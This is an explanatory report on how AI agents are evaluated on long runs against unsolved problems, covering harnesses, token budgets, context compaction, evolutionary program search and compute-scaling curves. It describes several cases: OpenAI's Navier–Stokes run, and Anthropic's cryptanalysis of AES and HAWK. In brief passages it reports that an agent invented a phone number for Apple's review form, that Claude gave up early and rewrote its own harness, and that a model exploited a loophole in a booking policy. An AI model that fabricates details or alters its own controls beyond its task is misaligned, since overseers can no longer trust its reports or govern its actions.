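# Evaluating AI agents that work on unsolved scientific problems

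## From single answers to long autonomous runs

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By 2026 such models had started to answer scientific questions that people had been unable to answer for generations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September about 10,000 copies of one model, working together, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

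Funders, regulators and AI companies rely on evaluations to measure what AI systems can do. Most evaluation methods originated in tests where a model gets a question and returns an answer. A single mathematical task shows how different those tests are from the work that produced the results of 2026.

### One task, three ways of working

In mathematics, a book is a set of triangles that all share one line, and each triangle is a page. The task is to draw a line between every two of 4n − 2 points and colour each line red or blue so that there is no red book with n − 1 pages and no blue book with n pages. For n = 2, there are six points and fifteen lines. No three lines may form a red triangle, and no blue line may belong to two blue triangles. This case is easy to solve by splitting the points into two groups of three, then colouring the lines inside each group blue and the lines between the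 groups red. For n = 50, there are 198 points and 19,503 lines, and the number of possible colourings has more than 5,800 digits.

Checking a colouring is far easier than finding one. A short program can take each line in turn and count the triangles of the same colour that contain it. For n = 50, this takes about four million small steps, which a laptop completes in seconds. Such a program, called a verifier, decides whether a proposed solution is correct, and its author doesn't need to know a solution. The research organisation Epoch AI included the general version of this task, a construction for any given n, in its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which are questions with no known answer. When Epoch AI released the first 14, it knew of no solution to any of them by a person or a machine.

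The simplest way to use a model here is to ask it once. The model reads the question as a string of tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. This is enough for six points, but for 198 the model would have to write out 19,503 colours without being able to test any of them, and a bad choice near the start would stay in the answer.

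A reasoning model writes a long working text before it answers, where it can try small cases, look for a pattern, notice that a colouring fails and start again. OpenAI trained its model o1 to work this way by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one failed. Writing more tokens takes more computation, and researchers call the computation that a trained model uses while working on a task test-time compute, or inference compute. Even with more of it, a model that only writes cannot carry out four million checks.

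Once it has tools, the model can write a search program, have other software run it, and read in the output that the best colouring so far still has, say, forty lines that break the rule. It then decides what to change. An agent is a model that acts in a loop like this, seeing the result of one step before it chooses the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the loop as the defining feature because it lets a system try different strategies and adapt them to what happens.

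The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and rules for when to stop. Many writers call it a scaffold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of an agent measures the model and harness together, because the harness affects the result. In the colouring task, a harness that doesn't record which searches have failed could make a strong model look weak.

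### Budgets and effort

A run is one attempt, from start to stop. An agent could keep trying colourings forever, so the evaluator sets a budget, which is a limit on the tokens, time or money the run can use. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products, gave each run ten hours and five million tokens. Because token types differ in cost, it counted each output token as two fresh input tokens, and each input token cached from an earlier step as a tenth of a fresh one. The agent could check its remaining budget.

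*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues for measuring the length of a run in input and output tokens rather than clock time. Clock time depends on both the model's speed and the time other programs take, and several agents working in parallel for an hour can use more computation than one agent does. But token counts leave out the computing done by programs the agent runs. An agent that writes a good search program and lets a supercomputer run it for a month has used few tokens and an enormous amount of ordinary computing. Epoch AI listed this case in advance as a reason to be cautious about a solution, because the machine might have needed less mathematical insight than the problem seemed to require. A careful account of a run therefore gives both the token count and the amount of ordinary computing.

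Results also depend on elicitation, the work an evaluator does to bring out a model's best performance, for instance by improving the instructions, tools or budget. Epoch AI did very little elicitation in its first attempts at its open problems. Staff typed the problems into the web applications of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could generally solve warm-up versions with known solutions. On the open problems, they sometimes persisted with numerical optimisation where a new concept was probably necessary, and sometimes recognised the problem as open and gave up. Epoch AI expected that the models would need much more time and resources than these attempts had given them, and began building a harness for longer attempts.

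### What the standard benchmark takes for granted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to compare models. In a classic benchmark, the questions have known answers, the model answers each one once, and its score is the percentage it gets right. When the model has no tools and no chance to revise, this is called a single-pass test. The format is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat the test and get nearly the same score.

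Evaluators have already moved a good way from exams. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a range that runs from single questions, through open-ended chat and automatically graded agent tasks, to long tasks in real settings, where people study a handful of runs in detail. Evaluators still follow exam habits across much of this range, but four of the exam's assumptions fail when the task is long and the problem is unsolved.

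Anthropic advises developers to write a reference solution for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and that the grading works. It adds that if a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is most likely broken. This is sensible advice for testing a product, but nobody can write a reference solution for an open problem, and repeated failure is to be expected. Those failures are hard to interpret because the model may be too weak, the verifier may be faulty, or the object in question may not exist. Epoch AI tried to limit the last risk by aiming for problems that their contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. Many questions don't even have a verifier. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gathered 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and used models to screen candidate answers, mainly to reject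 false ones before people examined the rest.

Once somebody publishes a solution, later models can look it up, so Epoch AI removes solved problems from its collection. The collection can show that AI systems have solved problems of a certain difficulty, but it cannot rank models by score as an exam does.

An exam score also leaves out the token limit, which can affect results substantially on some tests and hardly at all on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, collected the usual limits for several benchmarks and then tested models with much higher ones. The usual limit was 64,000 tokens per question for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and a million for the original FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems have known answers. Raising the FrontierMath limit to ten million added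 11.7 percentage points on average across six models, though the test used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, a limit about 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that gains differ because extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or missing.

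A larger token budget ought to help on tasks like the colouring one, which has a quick and exact verifier, but it might have to be very large. AISI found that in software and cybersecurity, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. Epoch AI asked its contributors how long the best-placed mathematician would need, working full time, for an even chance of solving their problems. The guesses ranged from one to four weeks for some problems to three to ten years for others, though the mathematicians warned that these might be no better than noise. AISI has not tested the relation in mathematics, but if it held there, even the easier open problems would take billions of tokens. Testing a model with a limit of a million would then show almost nothing about whether it could solve them.

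Large budgets undermine the third assumption, that attempts are cheap enough to repeat. Models give different answers on different occasions, so evaluators usually run each task several times and average the results. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one well-known experiment, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), at about $20,000, and nobody runs that hundreds of times. An OpenAI researcher estimated in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the Navier–Stokes run cost several million dollars. Kapoor and colleagues answer that only an average needs many samples, and that one success is enough to show that a thing can be done. This is right, but, as they also point out, a single success is weak evidence of what to expect from the next attempt, which a company needs to know when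 deciding whether to pay for a second run.

Finally, the exam is marked on the answer alone, not the working. A correct colouring is correct however the agent found it, but it may reveal little about the agent's ability, since the agent may have found the construction in an obscure paper or had a person's help at the decisive step. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention by a person. The log, a record of everything the agent did, showed that the agent had made up a telephone number for Apple's review form. It had also spent about $25 of the $1,000 cost on developing the app, and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A pass mark alone would have shown none of this. A mark can also understate what an agent achieved. Anthropic describes a flight-booking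 test that its model Opus 4.5 formally failed because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result.

### From repeated sampling to runs of several days

The first way to use more computation on a problem was to ask the model many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek model a set of real software faults to repair. With one attempt at each fault it repaired 15.9%, and with 250 it repaired 56%. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. The software came with tests that identified the working repairs. Without such a check, most of the benefit disappeared. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best automatic method of choosing a final answer improved only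 from 40.5% to 41.4%. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely noticed reasoning model whose scores rose with the time it spent thinking. On the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the company's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems. OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one answer per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000.

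Single agent runs then grew from minutes to days. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the software company Cursor had built a web browser using many agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The browser was buggy and incomplete, and Fortune warned that running hundreds of agents for days or weeks was expensive. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly two million times the usual allowance for a question in Humanity's Last Exam.

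## How an agent system works on an unsolved problem

An 88-hour run consists of a great many short steps, in which the system tests ideas and decides which of them to keep.

### The loop

The harness starts the run by giving the model the problem statement, a description of its tools and any instructions on how to work. For the colouring task with 198 points, the statement would define a book, and the tools would include the verifier and a way to run programs. The wording can decide the outcome, because an agent told to prove a conjecture will waste its budget if the conjecture is false, and nobody knows beforehand whether an open conjecture is true.

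The agent then proposes a candidate, perhaps a program that colours the lines in a repeating pattern. The verifier counts forty lines that break the rule. If that is the lowest count so far, the agent keeps the program, looks at where the forty lines lie and changes the pattern there. If ten changes leave the count at about forty, the agent drops the pattern and tries another.

Proofs rarely give such a clear signal. An agent can test a lemma, a smaller claim the proof depends on, by computing small cases, but this can refute the lemma, not prove it. It can ask another agent to look for gaps, though a second copy of the same model may miss the same ones. It can also translate the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but this takes a lot of extra work.

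Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview searched for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Cryptographers study such versions to judge how strong the full cipher is. A researcher built a harness in which Claude posed hypotheses and ran experiments to test them. In the session that produced the decisive idea, Claude first read what earlier agents had found and the criticisms of their work. It proposed and rejected several ideas before finding one that passed both a mathematical and a computational check. It then wrote a report, which later agents used to work out the rest of the attack.

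Dropping a good idea can do as much harm as keeping a bad one. Anthropic also had Claude study HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Two agents in that run looked into the same idea, and one dismissed it too early as infeasible. The other kept working on it, the two exchanged messages, and the idea became the key to the result. If the first agent had been working alone, the run might well have failed, and anyone reading its log would have seen only a sensible-looking decision to move on.

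### Memory and context compaction

At every step, the harness has to show the model the history of the run, including the output of its tools. Long runs far exceed the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, an average of 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. An agent with a million-token window would have filled it about 13 times with its own writing alone.

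Context compaction is a common way to work within the context window's limit. When the history has nearly filled the window, the harness has the model summarise the earlier turns, then deletes those turns and continues with the problem statement, the summary and perhaps the last few turns in full. The summary is much shorter than the text it replaces, so the model has to predict which details will matter later.

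Suppose an agent tries colourings that stay the same when the points rotate. It runs a ten-minute search from each of three starting patterns and finds nothing. If the summary records only that rotational colourings fail, it overstates a weak finding, and the agent may never return to them. If the summary omits the attempt, the agent may spend the next day repeating it. In a proof, the dangerous mistake is listing a lemma as established when the agent has only tested it up to n = 20. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a mistake like this tends to stay.

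An agent can reduce the damage by saving its programs, its current draft and a list of failed approaches, with the exact conditions of each failure, in files outside its context. In the AES work, a report served the same purpose between one agent and the next. Files preserve the exact wording, but they help only if the agent checks them at the right time. A model's failure late in a long run may therefore be due to how the harness handled its memory, and an evaluator needs the complete log to find out.

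### How a run ends

The simplest stopping rule ends the run when the verifier accepts a solution or the budget runs out. Many harnesses also let the agent stop when it decides that more work is pointless, which is much less reliable. In Anthropic's first attempts on AES, Claude declared that there was "nothing easy to find" and gave up, much as models had sometimes done in Epoch AI's first trials. The researcher then wrote that models tend to think the task impossible and need a lot of prompting. In response, Claude rewrote the harness to include instructions to search for new ideas, and the agents began to find some.

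The researcher next set a harder target, seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and sent three more substantive messages over the following three days. The researcher told Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to a different cipher, and to aim for findings that were hard to reach. The messages contained no cryptography. Claude found the main idea and, after writing a billion tokens in total, had the attack in the form that Anthropic published. If Claude had received only the original instructions, an evaluator would have recorded a failure.

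Most of the checking can also remain after a run finishes. Claude needed about a week for the AES attack, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Evolutionary program search

Some problems suit a more mechanical version of the loop, called evolutionary program search. The system keeps a collection of programs, a model writes altered versions of the better ones, and a scoring function determines which are kept. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this method to find large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts these among the first results on open problems that came from a language model. FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small model. Its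 successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of samples from stronger models.

The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the goal, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. For the colouring task, the score could be the number of lines that break the rule, with zero as the target. AlphaEvolve puts some of the higher-scoring programs into a prompt, and the model writes a changed version. The evaluator scores the new program, and if the score is good enough, the program joins the collection and can be used in later prompts. On its own, this process tends to fill the collection with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to evolve several separate populations, called islands. The other is to keep programs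 that differ in features such as length, as well as those with the best scores.

An agent system can look for a colouring by evolving programs that generate one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while mediocre ones often do not. A search through short programs therefore skips many of the mediocre objects. For 198 points, a few lines of code might specify the colours of all 19,503 pairs.

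Asking a language model for a new program is slow and expensive, and an ordinary search can test millions of candidates in the time one request takes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where each program is itself a search method. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and scores it by the best object it finds. One call to the model can then start a very large search that needs no further calls. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early in the run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do well near the end. In the harder generalizer mode, a program must produce a good object for any n, as Epoch AI's colouring task requires, and the evaluator tests it on a range of values.

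The team tried 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several, and fell short of it on some. One success was on the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved that it worked, and another system, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in Lean. AlphaEvolve could not supply the proof itself because its evaluator could only measure how good a construction was in the cases it tested.

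On a problem about autocorrelation inequalities, Georgiev and colleagues also compared runs with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. Runs with more threads beat the published record sooner but used more model calls in total. They also compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still several times cheaper overall, and running it many times beat the record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Using only the expensive model was not always best, and the team suspected that weaker models add variety.

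The method depends on a score that rises gradually as a solution improves. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled without one, and most unfinished proofs have no such score. Even a suitable problem may take time to set up. Georgiev and colleagues usually spent no more than a few hours preparing each problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Both accounts can be right, because writing a first evaluator is quick, but it takes much longer to learn what it should have measured by studying the odd programs that score well.

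In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four other evolutionary systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming, with 100 rounds in each run. The chain of ancestors from the best program back to the starting one typically contained only six programs in mathematics and four in programming. Most of the budget went on branches that contributed nothing to the final result. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier. Some of those lines may have been worth trying again, but the pattern appeared in nearly every run and looks much like the repeated work of an agent that has lost its notes.

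### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came from a much larger and less uniform system. The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid with viscosity ν under an outside force f:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0.

The condition on the right means that the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the behaviour of these equations one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, and it accepted a proof of any one of four statements as a solution. Under statements A and B, smooth motion always stays smooth, in unbounded space and in a space that repeats periodically respectively, while under C and D it can break down in those same two settings.

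OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a paper of more than 160 pages, proves statements C and D of the official problem. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region, that sets a resting fluid in motion. The fluid moves smoothly until time 1, but as that time approaches, its maximum speed grows without limit while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. C and D allow a force, so the proof settles the official problem. The theorem leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

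Any flow satisfies the first equation if we define f as the sum of the terms on the left side. It is hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that sum stays smooth, because the separate terms also become infinite and have to cancel. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks into a thin column. Let τ be the time left before the breakdown and h a fixed positive number below 1/100. The radius of the column shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), so its volume shrinks like τ^(3/2 − h). The flow's speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), so it falls to zero even as the speed goes to infinity. In a ring around the column, the terms do not yet cancel, so the proof adds a series of small, rapid pulses there whose momentum makes up the difference.

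OpenAI used an unreleased model that it had been training since August 28 and describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and some other problems, including easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message only members of their own group. Some groups received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others received C and D, so the effort did not depend on guessing the right answer.

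One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The move cannot have happened before about the fiftieth hour, so the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes took up at most the last 38 of the 88 hours.

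OpenAI staff continued to steer the agents by encouraging the groups to try different approaches. They then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to put the most useful findings from each group into new prompts. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups" in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The group that solved the problem, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, had received such prompts. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort. The staff decided how to allocate computation and which ideas to share between groups, but they do not appear to have supplied the mathematical ideas.

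The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Messages were therefore fairly rare, and most of what the agents wrote was their own working.

Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thought this step had received too little attention, since such translations had been extremely tedious until very recently. OpenAI published the Lean files for statements C and D and the Euler result as *NavierStokesAndEuler*, with instructions that let outsiders check the logic without trusting the agents or the company.

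OpenAI's announcement gives no cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems together would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. These estimates are rough because they leave out the tokens the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

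The announcement also leaves out the model's name and size, the number of groups and how the harness managed the agents' memory. OpenAI offered to show all its prompts to Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, the two mathematicians whose work had prompted the rumours, but it did not publish the prompts. It did not describe how the agents tested partial arguments before the Lean check, or say how many of their finished proofs turned out to be wrong. The paper has no section on the run. An outsider can therefore fully check the theorem but could not repeat the experiment, even with the same model and several million dollars.

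### Three runs of other shapes

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported a result that needed no such organisation. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, no faster than n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

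OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model and had not built a harness to guide it through possible proof strategies. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI published a shortened version of the model's reasoning but did not say in its announcement how long the successful run took or what it cost.

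Anthropic disclosed more about how it conducted its HAWK run, which it published in July. One researcher worked with several agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, in a harness similar to Claude Code, the company's coding product. The agents could run mathematical software and read published research. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours over a week and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Because the attack runs as a program from start to finish, Anthropic could test it directly and avoided the month of checking that the AES result had required.

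In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. The minimum influence depends on the polynomial's degree d, and PSI proved that it is at least about 1/d⁶. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum algorithm by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit of the input. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

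PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. PSI then set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so. The final version passed Lean's check, which also covered the statement of the original conjecture, according to Swayne (2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote a shorter exposition.

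Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepted the proof based on the Lean check and these readers, but he did not know how much the harness had contributed compared with the model. This makes the result hard to use as evidence about either one. PSI would have to run the model without its harness, or the harness with a weaker model, to separate their contributions.

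In the table, "not stated" means that the developer's announcement gives no information.

| | Navier–Stokes | Unit distance | HAWK | Aaronson–Ambainis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Unreleased OpenAI model; GPT-6 Astra for Lean | Unreleased OpenAI model | Claude Mythos Preview | Unreleased Anthropic model |
| **Duration** | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Not stated | About 60 hours | Proof on the third day |
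| **Agents** | About 10,000 in the successful group | Not stated | Several; number not stated | Several copies; number not stated |
| **Cost** | "Millions of dollars", from executives; no exact figure | Not stated | About $100,000 | Not stated |
| **Human role** | Chose problems, moved agents, passed ideas between groups | Chose the set of problems; rest not stated | One researcher, mostly project management | Two PSI staff led the effort; their part in the run not stated |
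| **Form of check** | Lean | Outside mathematicians | Working program | Lean and outside researchers |

A run's duration is a poor measure of its size. The Navier–Stokes agents worked about one and a half times as long as those on HAWK, but at Willison's prices they cost about 65 times as much.

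## Measuring success as a function of compute

In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's agents solved the problem with 130 billion tokens, but that single run did not show whether 10 billion would have been enough or how often the agents would succeed if OpenAI repeated it. To answer these questions, an evaluator has to run a model many times on many tasks and record how much compute each success took.

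### How to build a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score on a set of tasks against the compute it may use. McFadyen and colleagues gave every run a large token budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. A run that first succeeds at 2 million tokens would have failed with a limit of 1 million and passed with a limit of 3 million, so one long run also gives a result for every smaller budget. This takes less compute than testing the model separately at each budget.

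For run i, let s_i be the final score, which on most tasks is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for this run at budget t is

S_i(t) = s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if κ_i is at most t, and 0 otherwise. This is a single step up from 0 to s_i. The curve for a set of N runs is the average of their steps:

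S_agg(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

When every task is pass or fail, S_agg(t) is the share of runs that have succeeded by t. Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Four runs succeed, at 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million.

An evaluator also needs to know whether the curve was still rising at the cap, the largest budget in the test. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the growth rate there as

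g_cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where y is the height of the curve in percentage points. The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, converts it into the gain from a tenfold increase. The team treats anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau. In the example, with a cap of 50 million tokens, the last doubling raises the score from 60% to 80%, so the growth rate is about 66 points. With a cap of 20 million, the rate would be zero, because no run succeeded between 10 and 20 million tokens. The evaluator might then conclude that more compute would not help, although another run would succeed at 30 million.

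The formula uses multiples of the budget because scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the budget grows by the same factor. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes the same pattern. Measuring the upper part of a curve therefore takes far more tokens than measuring the lower part. If raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds ten points, adding another ten requires a budget of 100 million.

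METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, points out in a review of capability metrics that cutting a long run short is equivalent to giving the agent a small budget only if its behaviour doesn't depend on how much time it expects to have. A person with an hour to work on a problem goes about it differently from a person with a week. METR would ideally tell both people and agents their budget in advance, but says nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

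A curve of success against compute that is made from long runs can be much too low at very small budgets. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that with few tokens, a model often reasoned until it reached the limit and never gave an answer. Forcing it to answer within 4,000 tokens raised its accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME competition problems and by 56.2 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

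### Six models at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. In five of the ten runs on each task, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The harness compacted the history when it passed 130,000 tokens, and it stopped the run if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

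The team added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, in which agents always learned whether they had succeeded. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent has to exploit a weakness in a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. AISI ran the first test on ten models and the second on five.

In the table, the gain is the average rise in score from the usual limit to the limit in the study. The number after the ± is the spread across models.

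| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | Academic questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| **TerminalBench** | Command-line work | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | Software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
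| **HealthBench** | Medical advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| **Capture the flag** | Cybersecurity | 71 | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared |
| **The Last Ones** | Cybersecurity | 1 | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is almost as large as the gain, and 11.7 points on FrontierMath is only 1.4 of the twelve problems. Those problems are public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. A million tokens is probably too few for FrontierMath, but another dozen problems could give a very different gain.

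The gains in the table are hard to compare directly because the study raised the limit much more on some benchmarks than on others, by a factor of 78 on Humanity's Last Exam but only 1.4 on TerminalBench. For each tenfold increase in the limit, the average gain was about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. Compute therefore matters a lot on TerminalBench, even though its gain in the table is small.

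All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap of 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks at the cap of 50 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

The threshold for a plateau is so low that one or two runs can determine whether a result counts as one. Each model had 60 FrontierMath runs with feedback and 60 without. If one of the 60 runs in either condition succeeds in the second half of the budget, the growth rate is 5.5 points, which is too high for a plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, with 500 runs in each condition, ruling out a plateau requires two late successes.

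A curve can also be flat because runs end early. On FrontierMath, only about 6% of the runs without feedback used up their 10 million tokens. The rest ended because the model kept repeating an answer, even though the harness prompted it after each answer to consider a different approach. Raising the cap alone would hardly have changed these scores. A more forceful prompt might have, as it did in Anthropic's work on AES.

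An evaluator needs to know the height of the curve as well as its slope, as results on The Last Ones show. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two of the five models had reached a plateau by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had little left to gain because it was already completing a large share of the steps.

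The curve for The Last Ones shows the average number of steps completed. An average of 16 could mean that half the runs finished the attack and the others failed at the start, or that every run got stuck halfway. For anyone defending a network, these are very different results, so the number of complete attacks matters too. AISI found that no model could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

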